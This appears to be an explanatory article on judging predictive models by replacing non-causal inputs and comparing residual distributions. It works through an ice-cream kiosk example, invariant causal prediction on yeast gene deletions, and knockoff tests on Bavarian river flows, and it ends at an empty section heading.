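# Testing a trained predictor by perturbing its non-causal inputs and checking its residuals

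## What the test does, with a worked example

A predictive model takes a set of inputs and estimates a number, called the target, such as a river's flow next week or a patient's risk of kidney injury. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy on data that was not used to train it, but this does not show where the accuracy comes from. The model may track whatever drives the target, or it may rely on an input that merely rose and fell with the target during the period covered by the training data. In the second case, the model will lose accuracy if that correlation breaks.

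A fairly simple test can help tell these cases apart. An analyst takes the trained model, replaces the values of an input that should not matter, leaves the recorded outcomes alone, and checks whether the model's errors change. In *Causal Discovery using Model Invariance through Knockoff Interventions*, Ahmad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2022) call a model invariant if intervening on its non-causal inputs does not change the distribution of its errors. They mostly used this criterion to find out which inputs were causal, labelling an input causal when replacing it changed the errors. An analyst who wants to judge a model does the same computation but starts from inputs already known to be non-causal.

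### An ice-cream kiosk

Suppose the owner of a kiosk in a park wants to estimate each day's ice-cream sales before counting the till, in time to order the next day's stock. For every day of the past two summers, the owner has the afternoon temperature, the number of visitors through the park gate, the weight of wrappers in the bin beside the kiosk, sunscreen sales at the chemist across the road, and the morning paper's weather forecast. A model trained on these records predicts sales of 310 for a day on which the kiosk sold 340. The residual is the recorded outcome minus the prediction, which here is 30. Over many days the residuals form a distribution with a centre and a spread, and the test examines that distribution.

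Temperature and visitor numbers are causal inputs, meaning direct causes of the target, because each person buys more ice cream in hot weather and larger crowds buy more in total. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, explain that the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same when someone interferes with any other variable, so long as nobody interferes with the target itself. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) breaks this property into three conditions. The function that links the causes to the target and the distribution of the leftover noise are both the same in every setting, and the noise is independent of the causes. Peters and colleagues warn that the property can fail if the analyst leaves out a direct cause or replaces one with an indirect cause.

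The other three inputs are non-causal, meaning they have no effect on sales once the direct causes are fixed. They are non-causal for different reasons, and the differences matter later.

The wrappers are an effect of the target, since people buy ice creams and then throw the wrappers away. Effects are often excellent predictors, sometimes better than causes, because they reflect everything that affected the target, including whatever the recorded causes don't explain.

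Sunscreen sales and ice-cream sales rise together because sunny weather increases both. This makes sunny weather a confounder, a variable that causes both an input and the target. If the temperature reading captured everything about the weather that matters to ice-cream buyers, sunscreen sales would add no useful information. But a thermometer in the shade doesn't measure glare, so a model will also use sunscreen sales in its predictions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a more harmful example, a classifier that detects a diagnosis from patients' records at several hospitals. The hospitals differ both in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting markers become predictive of the diagnosis, and accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training set. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch,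 D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes another source of such associations, selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, genre and rating become associated in the data without either causing the other.

The morning forecast is an indirect cause of sales, because a promising forecast brings people to the park and they buy ice cream. The gate count is also an input, so the forecast adds no information once the model has that count. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the same kind of chain, in which a cause acts through an intermediate step, to separate two claims that are easily confused. One is that an input adds no information about the target given the other inputs, and the other is that intervening on the input does not change the target. The paper uses a duplicated input to distinguish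 a third claim, that a model's output does not depend on the input. Each copy is redundant given the other, but a model that averages the two depends on both. In the kiosk example, the weight of the wrappers in the bin is informative about sales even though emptying the bin would not change them. The forecast adds nothing to a complete record of the direct causes, but changing it would change sales.

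An association like the one between wrappers and sales is a spurious correlation because it does not come from the input causing the target. It can change when conditions change, for example if the park puts in a second bin or the supplier switches to lighter paper. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether a model should use such an association, given the intended use. A kiosk owner who checks the bin every day might reasonably keep the wrappers as an input.

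### Changing an input and changing the world

The test changes the values given to the predictor and leaves the park itself unchanged. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) formally distinguish the true features of an object from the values that someone plugs into an algorithm. Input replacement changes only the plugged-in value and leaves the recorded outcome and the other inputs as they were. A world intervention sets the variable in the real system and lets everything it affects respond. The test is informative because, for some inputs, these two operations lead to the same data.

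If a prankster had tipped two kilograms of extra wrappers into the bin one evening, that day's sales, temperature, gate count, forecast and sunscreen sales would all have been the same. The row of data for that day would have been the original row with only the wrapper figure changed, which is what input replacement produces. The residual on the altered row is therefore the error the model would have made if the prank had happened. This holds only if no other input depends on the wrappers. If the owner also recorded the number of wasps around the bin, the prank would have raised that number too, so a row with many wrappers and few wasps would describe a day that the prank could not have produced.

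Sunscreen behaves the same way. A half-price offer at the chemist would shift sunscreen sales and leave the ice creams alone.

Temperature affects the kiosk's sales, so it would have sold more if the afternoon had been ten degrees hotter. Input replacement writes the hotter temperature into the row but keeps the cooler day's sales, so the recorded outcome no longer matches the inputs. A perfect causal model would correctly predict high sales for the hotter day and therefore show a large residual. Residuals that grow after a cause is replaced are evidence that the model responds to that cause, and they do not count against the model.

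The forecast is a harder case because printing a false one would change the number of visitors, and through them the sales, while replacing the input changes neither. The replacement imitates an experiment in which someone prints a false forecast but also keeps the number of visitors the same. Sales would not change in that experiment, so the recorded outcome is still the right one to compare with. But the result doesn't show how a real change in forecasts would affect the kiosk.

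### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. The analyst decides which inputs have no direct effect on the target, using knowledge of the system. The model's own weights cannot settle this, since they are what the test is meant to judge.

2. Choose the replacement. In marginal replacement the new value is a random draw from the input's overall distribution, and shuffling the column of wrapper weights across days achieves this. In conditional replacement the new value comes from the input's distribution given the other inputs, so that a hot, crowded day receives a wrapper weight typical of hot, crowded days. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, analyse a practical recipe for it: regress the input on the other inputs, shuffle the leftovers of that regression across rows, and add them back to the fitted values. The recipe is valid if the leftovers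 are independent of the other inputs. Ahmad and colleagues also tried the column's mean plus noise, uniform draws between its minimum and maximum, draws from an unrelated distribution, and knockoffs, synthetic copies that preserve the inputs' joint distribution. Specialists disagree about the choice: Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds, while *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that it misleads when a flexible model meets correlated inputs.

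3. Predict again. The trained model receives the altered rows. Nobody retrains it, and the outcomes and the remaining columns stay as they were.

4. Compare the two residual distributions. Ahmad and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and scales it by the sample sizes. The textbook version assumes two independent samples, whereas here the same days supply both. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead compare the losses row by row, with a paired test such as the Wilcoxon.

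5. Perturb a causal input as a control. The residuals ought to change. If they do not, then either the model does not respond to the cause or the comparison is too weak to detect a response, and an unchanged result for the non-causal inputs is worth very little.

Step 4 tests for residual invariance, where the distribution of residuals is the same before and after the change. Prediction invariance is stricter and requires each prediction to stay the same. Veitch and colleagues formalise the strict version, which they call counterfactual invariance, and point out that agreement between distributions is weaker than agreement case by case. A model can change every prediction and still produce the same distribution of residuals.

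### The example in numbers

A simplified version of the kiosk example has three quantities, each measured as a deviation from its average in convenient units. X is the temperature. Sales are Y = X + e, where e is everything else that affects sales. The wrapper weight is S = Y + h, where h is litter that blows in or out of the bin. X, e and h are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, so Y has variance 2 and S has variance 3.

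Subtracting X from S gives e + h. Since e and h are equally variable, the best guess at e is half of that sum. The best predictor of Y from both inputs is therefore X + 0.5(S − X), or 0.5X + 0.5S. Its residual is (e − h)/2, with variance 0.5. The best predictor that uses X alone is X itself, which leaves a residual of e, with variance 1.0. The model with the wrappers is much better by the usual standard, since it halves the squared error.

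Suppose that on one day X = 1, e = 0.4 and h = −0.2, so Y = 1.4 and S = 1.2. The mixed predictor gives 1.1, leaving a residual of 0.3. If we replace S with −0.8, a value from another day, the prediction drops to 0.1 and the residual rises to 1.3. The predictor that uses only X gives 1.0 in both cases.

Over all days, marginal replacement substitutes an independent draw S* for S. The mixed predictor's residual becomes X + e − 0.5X − 0.5S*, which is 0.5X + e − 0.5S*. These terms are independent and have variances 0.25, 1 and 0.75, so the residual variance rises from 0.5 to 2.0. Conditional replacement keeps the day's real temperature X and redraws the two noises, so the new value is X + e* + h*. The X terms cancel and the residual is e − 0.5(e* + h*), with variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The rise is smaller because the replacement value still includes the day's temperature.

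As a control, shuffling X in the same way raises the residual variance of the mixed predictor from 0.5 to 1.0, and that of the temperature-only predictor from 1.0 to 3.0. The table also includes a predictor that always returns the average.

| Inputs to the model | 0.5X + 0.5S | X alone | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded values | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S replaced, marginal | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S replaced, conditional | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
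| X replaced, marginal (control) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

If someone actually set the wrapper weight at random, the mixed predictor's residual variance would be 2.0, as in the marginal row. Actually setting the temperature at random, with the same variance as before, would leave the residual variances at 0.5 and 1.0, because sales and wrappers would follow the temperature. The increases in the control row occur only when the temperature values are changed in the computer.

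Whether using S helps depends on the variance of h. Suppose the park moves the bin to a windier spot and that variance rises from 1 to 4. The mixed predictor's residual variance becomes (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, worse than the 1.0 of the predictor that uses temperature alone. The two predictors do equally well when the variance of h is 3, and below that the owner does better with the wrappers, even if the mixed model fails the test badly.

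### Why the increase is 2b²

These increases follow a general rule. Suppose the model predicts aX + bS, with a and b fitted by least squares, and let r be its residual. Least squares makes r uncorrelated with both X and S, because if any correlation remained, changing the weights could reduce the squared error further. Replacing S with S* changes the residual to r + b(S − S*).

Under marginal replacement, S* is independent of everything else in the row and has the same variance as S, so their difference has variance 2 × Var(S). Because r is uncorrelated with both, the residual variance rises by 2b² × Var(S). In the example, it rises by 2 × 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, from 0.5 to 2.0.

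Under conditional replacement, S and S* share the part of S that X predicts, so that part cancels in the difference. Only the variation of S around its predicted value remains, and the rise is 2b² × Var(S given X). This is exact when the predicted part is a linear function of X, as it is for normal variables. Given X, the variance of S equals the variance of e + h, which is 2, so the rise is 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.0.

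*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives the marginal formula for a regression whose noise is independent of every input. The kiosk breaks that assumption because the wrappers contain e, the noise in sales, but the least-squares argument does not require that independence. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gives a more general result for any linear model, however its weights were chosen. Under squared error, marginal replacement adds 2b times the covariance of S with Y − aX. For a least-squares fit, that covariance equals b × Var(S), which gives the rule above.

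The rule can fail completely for other coefficients, as it does for the badly tuned predictor 2X + 0.5S. Y − 2X happens to be uncorrelated with S, so marginal replacement leaves the residual variance at 2.75. Because all the variables are normal, the whole residual distribution stays the same, even though every prediction moves by half the difference between the old and new wrapper weights. Conditional replacement does reveal the predictor's dependence on S, raising the residual variance to 3.75.

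Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that when the model and the conditional draws are both accurate, conditional replacement raises the squared error by twice as much as the best possible model's error would rise without the input. In the example, dropping S and refitting raises the squared error by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.0, while conditional replacement raises it by 1.0. Half of that 1.0 comes from losing the information in S, and the other half comes from predicting from a wrong value of S as if it were the real one. Averaging the predictions over n conditional draws shrinks the second part, which lowers the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/n.

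Because the increase depends on the square of b, small weights are hard to detect. With a weight of 0.05 on the wrappers instead of 0.5, the marginal increase would be 0.015 instead of 1.5, and it would take a great many days of records to distinguish that from chance. The conditional version can also miss a large weight if the other inputs almost determine S, because replacing S then changes its value very little. An unchanged residual distribution is therefore compatible with some use of the input, and how much depends on the sample size and on the replacement.

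Passing the test also doesn't show that a predictor is accurate. The constant predictor in the table passes with either kind of replacement, because its output depends on no input at all. It is as invariant as a predictor can be, but its residual variance is 2.0, twice that of the temperature-only predictor. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones. The control row in the table exposes the constant predictor, since shuffling temperature doesn't change its residuals either. But the control doesn't test accuracy. A predictor that returned −X, and so forecast fewer sales on hotter days, would pass on S, and shuffling X would change its residual variance from 5.0 to 3.0. It would pass both checks while forecasting worse than the plain average.

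## Gene deletions in yeast: comparing residuals across real experiments

Residual invariance began as a way to find causes. In invariant causal prediction, proposed by Peters and colleagues, the analyst collects data under several different conditions, called environments, without replacing any values, and looks for inputs that predict the target in the same way in every environment. The full set of direct causes does this as long as nobody interferes with the target itself. In *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, Weichwald and Peters (2020) give an example in which alcohol may affect the brain differently in different people, but brain activity affects reaction time in the same way in everyone. A model that predicts reaction time from the brain signals that directly affect it would therefore also work for a new person.

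### Testing every subset of inputs

The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand which inputs are causes. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, the analyst fits a regression and tests whether its residuals have the same distribution in every environment. The analyst then keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The slower one fits the regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than expected by chance. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares each environment's residuals with the rest, using a t-test for the mean and an F-test for the variance. This version ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

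The kiosk example shows why the answer is an intersection. As before, sales are Y = X + e and the wrapper weight is S = Y + h, where X is temperature and X, e and h each have variance 1. Suppose the weather is more changeable in a second summer, which raises the variance of X to 4. Or suppose the weather stays the same but the park moves the bin, which raises the variance of h to 4. The table gives the residual variance of the best regression in the first summer and then in the second.

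| Inputs in the regression | Weather changes | Bin moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, then 5.0: fails | 2.0, then 2.0: passes |
| X | 1.0, then 1.0: passes | 1.0, then 1.0: passes |
| S | 0.67, then 0.83: fails | 0.67, then 1.33: fails |
| X and S | 0.5, then 0.5: passes | 0.5, then 0.8: fails |
| Intersection | X | Empty |

When only the weather changes, the regression on temperature and wrappers passes because nothing has disturbed the link between sales and litter. Temperature alone also passes, so the intersection excludes wrappers. When only the bin moves, even the empty subset passes, because sales vary exactly as much as before. The method therefore identifies no causes, which is unhelpful but not incorrect.

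If each test is run at the 5% level, the answer contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the full set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and it passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the answer, which is the intersection of all passing subsets, cannot contain anything outside it. However, an input missing from the answer may still be a cause.

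The method also assumes that no environment acts directly on the target, that no hidden confounder links the target to its causes, and that the regression has the right form. Peters and colleagues argue that violations usually make every subset fail, which gives an empty answer. They also prove that, under some further conditions, a wrong answer will contain indirect causes of the target but none of its effects. In their simulations, which covered 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each, the rate of false selections stayed at or below the intended 5%, while the competing methods reached 40% and more. The method was less successful at recovering the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 of the settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-normal noise.

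The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so 12 inputs require 4,096 regressions. Peters and colleagues studied which American pupils go on to earn a degree, and 1,565 of their 8,192 subsets passed. Their two environments were pupils living within ten miles of a four-year college and pupils living further away, so an environment need not be an experiment. The search can stop early if the empty subset passes, since the intersection must then be empty. Otherwise the analyst can limit the size of the subsets or screen the inputs first, at the risk of screening out a cause.

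### What the yeast data confirmed

Yeast data allowed an unusually direct check of the method. Kemmeren and colleagues (2014) measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of unperturbed yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. If the method identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, and the dataset includes a strain without gene A, the analyst can check whether gene B's activity changed in that strain.

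Peters and colleagues treated the unperturbed samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They divided the deletions into three groups and searched for the effects of each group's genes using only the other two, so that they never inferred a gene's effects from its own deletion. They also left out any strain in which the target gene was deleted, because that deletion would act directly on the target.

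The researchers could not test every subset of 6,170 genes, so for each target they used boosting, a standard prediction method, to choose ten candidate genes. They then tested only subsets of at most three candidates, which reduced the number of subsets per target from 1,024 to 176. They kept a result only if it identified a single cause and at least one subset fitted the data reasonably well. They set the significance level to allow at most a 1% chance of even one false discovery in the whole search, if the assumptions held.

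Six of the eight effects that passed and could be checked were confirmed. An effect counted as confirmed if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its range in unperturbed yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet that criterion, so eight pairs chosen at random would include six or more confirmed pairs roughly once in 70,000 attempts. Two other causal discovery methods each had two confirmed pairs in their top eight, and ranking pairs by correlation gave one or two.

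This is good evidence that the method finds real effects, but eight pairs are too few to measure its accuracy. Six successes out of eight give a standard 95% interval of 35% to 97%. The results also depended on how well the model was required to fit. With a looser requirement, the method returned 21 pairs, of which nine were confirmed.

Two failures out of eight would also be very unlikely if the chance of any error were 1%, so either some assumption was false or the check counted a true effect as a failure. Peters and colleagues mention hidden variables, nonlinear relationships and deletions that disturbed other parts of the network as possible problems. The check relied on a single measurement per deletion. It also couldn't separate direct causes from indirect ones, because deleting either can change the target.

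### Curved relationships and time series

The yeast analysis used straight-line regressions, which can fail badly when the true relationship is curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case in which the linear method identifies an effect as a cause. In the notation of the kiosk example, the target is Y = X + 0.5X² + e, and one of its effects is S = X² + e + h, where e and h are equally variable. The environments shift X. A straight line in X misses the curve by an amount that depends on the typical size of X, so the regression on X alone fails the test. But Y − X − 0.5S equals (e − h)/2, which doesn't involve X. Only the regression on both X and S passes, so the method wrongly includes S among the causes.

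Their remedy, which they call the invariant residual distribution test, is to pool the data from all environments, fit a flexible nonlinear regression and compare the residual distributions between environments. In simulations they compared this with five other kinds of test. A version that fitted smooth curves and then compared the spread and location of the residuals was always the best or close to it. It assumes that the noise is equally variable at all values of the inputs. All six kinds kept false selections below 5%, but they often missed causes. On a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right set, the scores reached about a third for a target with one cause and about a tenth for a target with three. More data could make the results worse, because small errors in the fitted curve became statistically significant and led the test to reject the true causes.

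Heinze-Deml and colleagues also applied the nonlinear method to national fertility rates, with continents as environments and a different form of the test. Three subsets passed, but their intersection was empty because infant mortality and under-five mortality are so closely correlated that either can stand in for the other. Every passing subset contained one of the two, so the researchers concluded that at least one is a cause, but they could not tell which.

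In a time series, the dates when conditions changed may be unknown. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, divide the record at a grid of possible dates and compare the residuals between many pairs of blocks. They run simulated noise through the same regression to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. They also include past values of every variable in the regression, so that ordinary persistence from month to month isn't mistaken for a change. The method needs conditions to change at some point because it relies on comparing residuals under different conditions.

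The result can depend on which quantity is compared. Pfister and colleagues studied the monthly exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017, with nine candidate causes. After they accounted for past values, the mean and the regression coefficients were fairly stable and only the residual variance changed. Tests for shifts in the mean or the coefficients therefore could not reject even the empty subset of candidates, but tests of the variance could.

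They also describe a change that pooled residuals cannot reveal. Let Y = X + e for the first hundred observations and Y = −X + e for the next hundred, with X and e both standard normal. A regression on all the data gives a slope of about zero, so the residuals are roughly X + e and then −X + e, which have the same distribution even though the relationship has reversed. Heinze-Deml and colleagues warn of the same weakness and suggest checking whether the residuals are correlated with the inputs within each environment.

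### When the model is already trained

Testing a finished model involves no refitting, so there is no need to search through subsets. Keeping the weights fixed also sometimes makes changes easier to see. In the reversed-slope example, a model trained only on the first hundred observations would predict Y = X. Its residual variance would be 1 before the reversal and 5 after it, because training did not average the two slopes.

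The larger difference is that the test uses artificial replacements instead of real environments. For a causal input such as the kiosk's temperature, residuals should stay stable across real environments but change when the input is replaced.

Comparing real environments also tests a model only against changes that happened to occur. If two summers differ only in their weather, the kiosk model that uses both temperature and wrappers has a residual variance of 0.5 in each, so the comparison doesn't reveal that the model relies on the bin. Replacing the wrapper column does reveal it. But the replacement doesn't show whether the link between wrappers and sales is likely to break, whereas data from a summer in which the bin moved would show it breaking.

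Invariant causal prediction also can't supply the list of non-causal inputs needed for the test on a trained model. Its guarantee covers only the inputs it selects as causes, so the inputs it leaves out are a mixture of non-causes and causes it failed to detect.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking whether a model's residuals are correlated with a non-causal input can't substitute for replacing that input. If a model correctly gives the target's average for any values of the target's causes, its residuals are uncorrelated with those causes, but they can still be correlated with effects of the target, with proxies and with variables that share a hidden cause with it. The temperature-only kiosk model leaves the residual e, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the wrappers because they contain e. The model that uses the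 wrappers leaves (e − h)/2, which is uncorrelated with them, as least-squares residuals are with any input to the fit. The check would therefore flag the model that ignores the bin and pass the one that relies on it.

Berarducci and colleagues instead require the covariance between each input and the causal model's residuals to be the same in two environments, whether or not it is zero. For the kiosk's wrappers this covariance is 1, and it stays at 1 if the weather becomes more changeable or the bin moves. It would change if the supplier switched to lighter paper. Their method adds a penalty to ordinary regression that pulls the weights towards values that meet this condition. With a large enough penalty, the weights approach the causal ones if the condition holds for the causal model and the environments differ enough.

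Without those conditions, stable weights are not necessarily causal. One of their simulations included a hidden confounder and an intervention on the target itself. The stable solution there gave the cause a weight of 0.44, when its causal weight was 1, and gave an effect of the target a weight of −0.92, when its causal weight was 0.

They also tried the method on a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal structure is known. They predicted an infrared sensor's reading from 17 inputs, five of them direct causes. Over the 857 pairs of environments in which the procedure applied a penalty, it identified an average of 3.19 causes, compared with 3.23 for ordinary regression. It correctly excluded 68% of the other inputs, compared with 64% for regression. The small gain is understandable because nothing in the tunnel depends on that sensor's reading, so ordinary regression had no effects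 of the target to use as predictors.

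## River flows and climate series: knockoff inputs in a trained forecaster

For rivers and climate, an analyst usually has one long record and no set of experiments like the yeast deletions. Ahmad and colleagues work around this by training one model on the record and then giving it artificial inputs. This is the most direct form of the residual test, although they use it to look for causes, not to judge the model.

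The method starts by training a single network, DeepAR, on several series measured at the same times, such as the daily flows of three rivers. DeepAR is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one time step after another and carries a summary of the past forward. For each future step, it outputs a mean, which serves as the prediction, and a variance.

They then make a knockoff of every series without using the target. To find out whether the Iller affects the Danube, they replace the real Iller series with its knockoff in the trained network's input and keep the other inputs unchanged. The network forecasts the Danube over many stretches of time, called forecast windows, once with the real Iller and once with the knockoff. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a significance level between 5% and 10% compares the two sets of errors. If they differ significantly, Ahmad and colleagues conclude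 that the Iller's flow is a cause of the Danube's. They repeat this with each series as the target, so three rivers give six ordered pairs to test.

### How to build a knockoff

If the analyst replaced the Iller with arbitrary numbers, the network's errors might grow just because it had never been trained on such inputs. Knockoffs are a way to avoid this. Barber and Candès introduced them in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) for choosing the inputs to a regression while limiting the share of false choices. Swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the originals and knockoffs unchanged, a property called exchangeability. A knockoff of the Iller must therefore have the same correlation with the real Danube as the real Iller has. Shuffled columns lack this property, and Barber and Candès warn that using them instead can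 lead to extremely poor control of false choices.

For normally distributed inputs, a formula gives the covariances of the knockoffs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and let S be a diagonal matrix with one entry, s, for each input. The knockoffs have covariance Σ among themselves and Σ − S with the originals. Because S is zero off the diagonal, each knockoff has the same covariance with every other input as its original does. Its covariance with its original is the input's variance minus s, so a larger s makes the two less alike. The analyst makes the entries of S as large as possible while keeping 2Σ − S free of negative eigenvalues, because otherwise no such joint distribution exists.

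In the kiosk example, the temperature has variance 1, the wrapper weight has variance 3, and their covariance is 1. Setting s = 3 for the wrappers makes the knockoff uncorrelated with the real weight. The knockoff is then 1.5 times the temperature, minus 0.5 times the real wrapper weight, plus fresh noise with variance 1.5. On a day with a temperature of 1 and a wrapper weight of 1.2, the knockoff is centred on 0.9. Over all days, it has the same variance as the real weight and the same covariance with the temperature.

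The guarantee that Barber and Candès proved doesn't apply to the Jena method. They fit a model to the originals and knockoffs together and compare each original's importance with that of its knockoff, whereas Ahmad and colleagues train on the originals alone and insert the knockoffs afterwards. The guarantee also concerns a different kind of error, which is choosing an input that adds no information about the target given the other inputs. The wrappers do add information, so choosing them would count as correct in the knockoff framework.

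### How much a knockoff changes the errors

The earlier argument for a least-squares model with weight b on the replaced input also works for knockoffs, because a knockoff combines the inputs with fresh noise, and the residual is uncorrelated with both. The difference between the original and the knockoff has variance 2 × Var − 2 × (Var − s) = 2s, so the residual variance rises by 2b²s. For the wrappers, this is 2 × 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, the same as for marginal replacement, even though the knockoff, unlike a shuffled value, is consistent with the day's temperature.

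The condition on S limits this effect, because an entry s can be at most twice the conditional variance of its input given the other inputs. As with conditional replacement, the effect is therefore close to zero when the other inputs nearly determine the replaced one.

Suppose the kiosk owner weighs the wrappers again on a second scale, whose error has a variance of 0.01. The best model ignores the second reading and still gives the first a weight of 0.5. But given the temperature and the second reading, the first has a variance of only about 0.01, so s is at most 0.02. Replacing the first reading therefore raises the residual variance from 0.50 to at most 0.51, and the owner could easily conclude that the model doesn't use the litter. Similarly, if two gauges were a short distance apart on the same river, replacing the readings from one would barely raise the residual variance, even if the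 model used them.

Replacing both readings at once does not fix the problem with knockoffs of this kind. The differences between the originals and their knockoffs have the diagonal covariance matrix 2S, so replacing several inputs adds only 2b²s to the residual variance for each of them, which in this example is still at most 0.01. If the owner instead redrew both readings together from their joint distribution given the temperature, the residual variance would rise by 1.0.

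This is a difficulty for Ahmad, Denzler and Shadaydeh's *Group Interventions on Deep Networks for Causal Discovery in Subsystems* (2025), which extends the method to test whole groups of series by replacing every member of a group with its own knockoff. They found that knockoffs became more correlated with their originals as the number of variables grew, as happens when s shrinks. They suggest this may be one reason the method became less accurate as they added groups.

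The residual check can also miss a model's use of an input when that input doesn't improve the predictions. Let b* be the weight that the best linear model would give the input, and b the weight that the actual model gives it. Replacing the input with its knockoff raises the residual variance by 2bb*s. If the input is useless, b* is zero, so the variance stays the same even though every prediction changes. For nonlinear models too, the residual distribution can change only if the input carries information about the target that the other inputs lack, provided that the knockoffs are exact, the observations are independent and none of them was used in training.

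### Six pairs of rivers, then thousands

Ahmad and colleagues tried the method on average daily flows from 2017 to 2019 at three Bavarian gauges: the Iller at Kempten, the Danube at Dillingen and the Isar at Lenggries. The Iller joins the Danube upstream of Dillingen, and its water takes about a day to get from Kempten to Dillingen. The Isar joins the Danube downstream of Dillingen. So the Iller's effect on the Danube is the only causal link among the six ordered pairs.

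The study compared knockoffs with three other replacements and with three established causal discovery methods. One of these methods, linear Granger causality, checks whether the past of one series improves a linear forecast of another. The last row of the table gives the results for a rule that always outputs "no link".

| Method | Real link found | False links, out of 5 | Pairs right, out of 6 |
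|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Uniform draws | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Draws from an unrelated distribution | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Mean plus noise | No | 3 | 2 |
| PCMCI+ | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| VARLiNGAM | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Linear Granger causality | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Always "no link" | No | 0 | 5 |

Knockoffs ranked first, but six pairs provide very little evidence. The rule that ignores the data gets five right, and a method that picked one pair at random as the only link would have a one in six chance of getting all six right. The pairs also aren't independent, because they come from the same three series and reflect the same storms.

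The results also varied between papers. Ahmad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) had analysed the same gauges over the same years in *Causal Inference in Non-linear Time-series using Deep Networks and Knockoff Counterfactuals*. In that paper, linear Granger causality found a false link from the Danube to the Iller and none from the Isar to the Danube. In the 2022 paper, it found a link from the Isar to the Danube and none from the Danube to the Iller.

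*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger test, and two of the knockoff method's three developers co-wrote it. The paper maps which river gauges lie upstream of which, using 666 gauges in eastern Germany with readings every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023, and takes thousands of small networks from the map. It scores each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a real link above an absent one. Guessing scores 0.5.

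On 7,521 networks of five stations, the knockoff method scored 0.78 and linear Granger causality 0.80. The rule that smaller rivers flow into larger ones scored 0.75. Over all 11 collections of networks, the knockoff method ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. It scored higher than the linear method on two collections, the same on two and lower on seven. It scored lower than the size rule on networks that form a single chain, with 0.65 against 0.70 for chains of five stations.

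The comparison was somewhat unfair to the knockoff method, which ran with one group of settings chosen on ten networks, while the other methods were scored with their best settings on each collection. Even so, Stein and colleagues found no evidence that the knockoff method's ability to model nonlinear relationships gave it an advantage on rivers. The scores also measure only how well a method ranks the pairs, not how often a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm.

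### Two readings of a changed residual

In the 2021 analysis, replacing the Isar's flow with its knockoff changed the network's errors in forecasting the Danube at Dillingen. Ahmad and colleagues counted this as a false link because water from the Isar cannot reach that gauge. The result would still be useful to someone checking the forecaster. Rain falls on both catchments and the network had no rainfall data, so it probably used the Isar's flow as an indicator of recent rain. Its Danube forecasts could then go wrong if a storm missed one of the catchments, or if a reservoir on the Isar changed its release schedule.

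Both readings start from the fact that the model uses an input containing information the other inputs lack. Such an input may be a cause of the target, but it may also be an effect of the target or share a hidden cause with it. To conclude that the input is a cause, Ahmad and colleagues assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the recorded series include every common cause. If that holds and effects always come later than their causes, only causes can improve a forecast once the other series' histories are known.

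But this assumption rules out the confounded inputs that a robustness check is meant to find. It also fails when the data come from three river gauges and no rain gauge, and Ahmad and colleagues mention rainfall as a possible confounder. A robustness check relies instead on outside knowledge that the input is not a cause. For the Isar, a map provides that knowledge.

The residuals cannot show whether an input drives the target. Suppose a second system has the same variances and covariances as the kiosk, but the input in the place of the wrappers does drive the target. If everything is normally distributed, the fitted model, the knockoffs and both residual distributions would be the same as for the kiosk. The test would therefore give the same answer for both systems, even though the input is causal in only one of them.

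Other methods for finding causes in time series face the same problem. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of hidden confounders among the assumptions that are difficult or impossible to verify in real data. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods, none of which was designed to handle hidden confounders. The comparison did not include the knockoff method. Ahmad and colleagues (2025) wrote that such methods mainly support initial investigations and that interpreting the results requires experts in the field.

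### Brain scans, vegetation and El Niño

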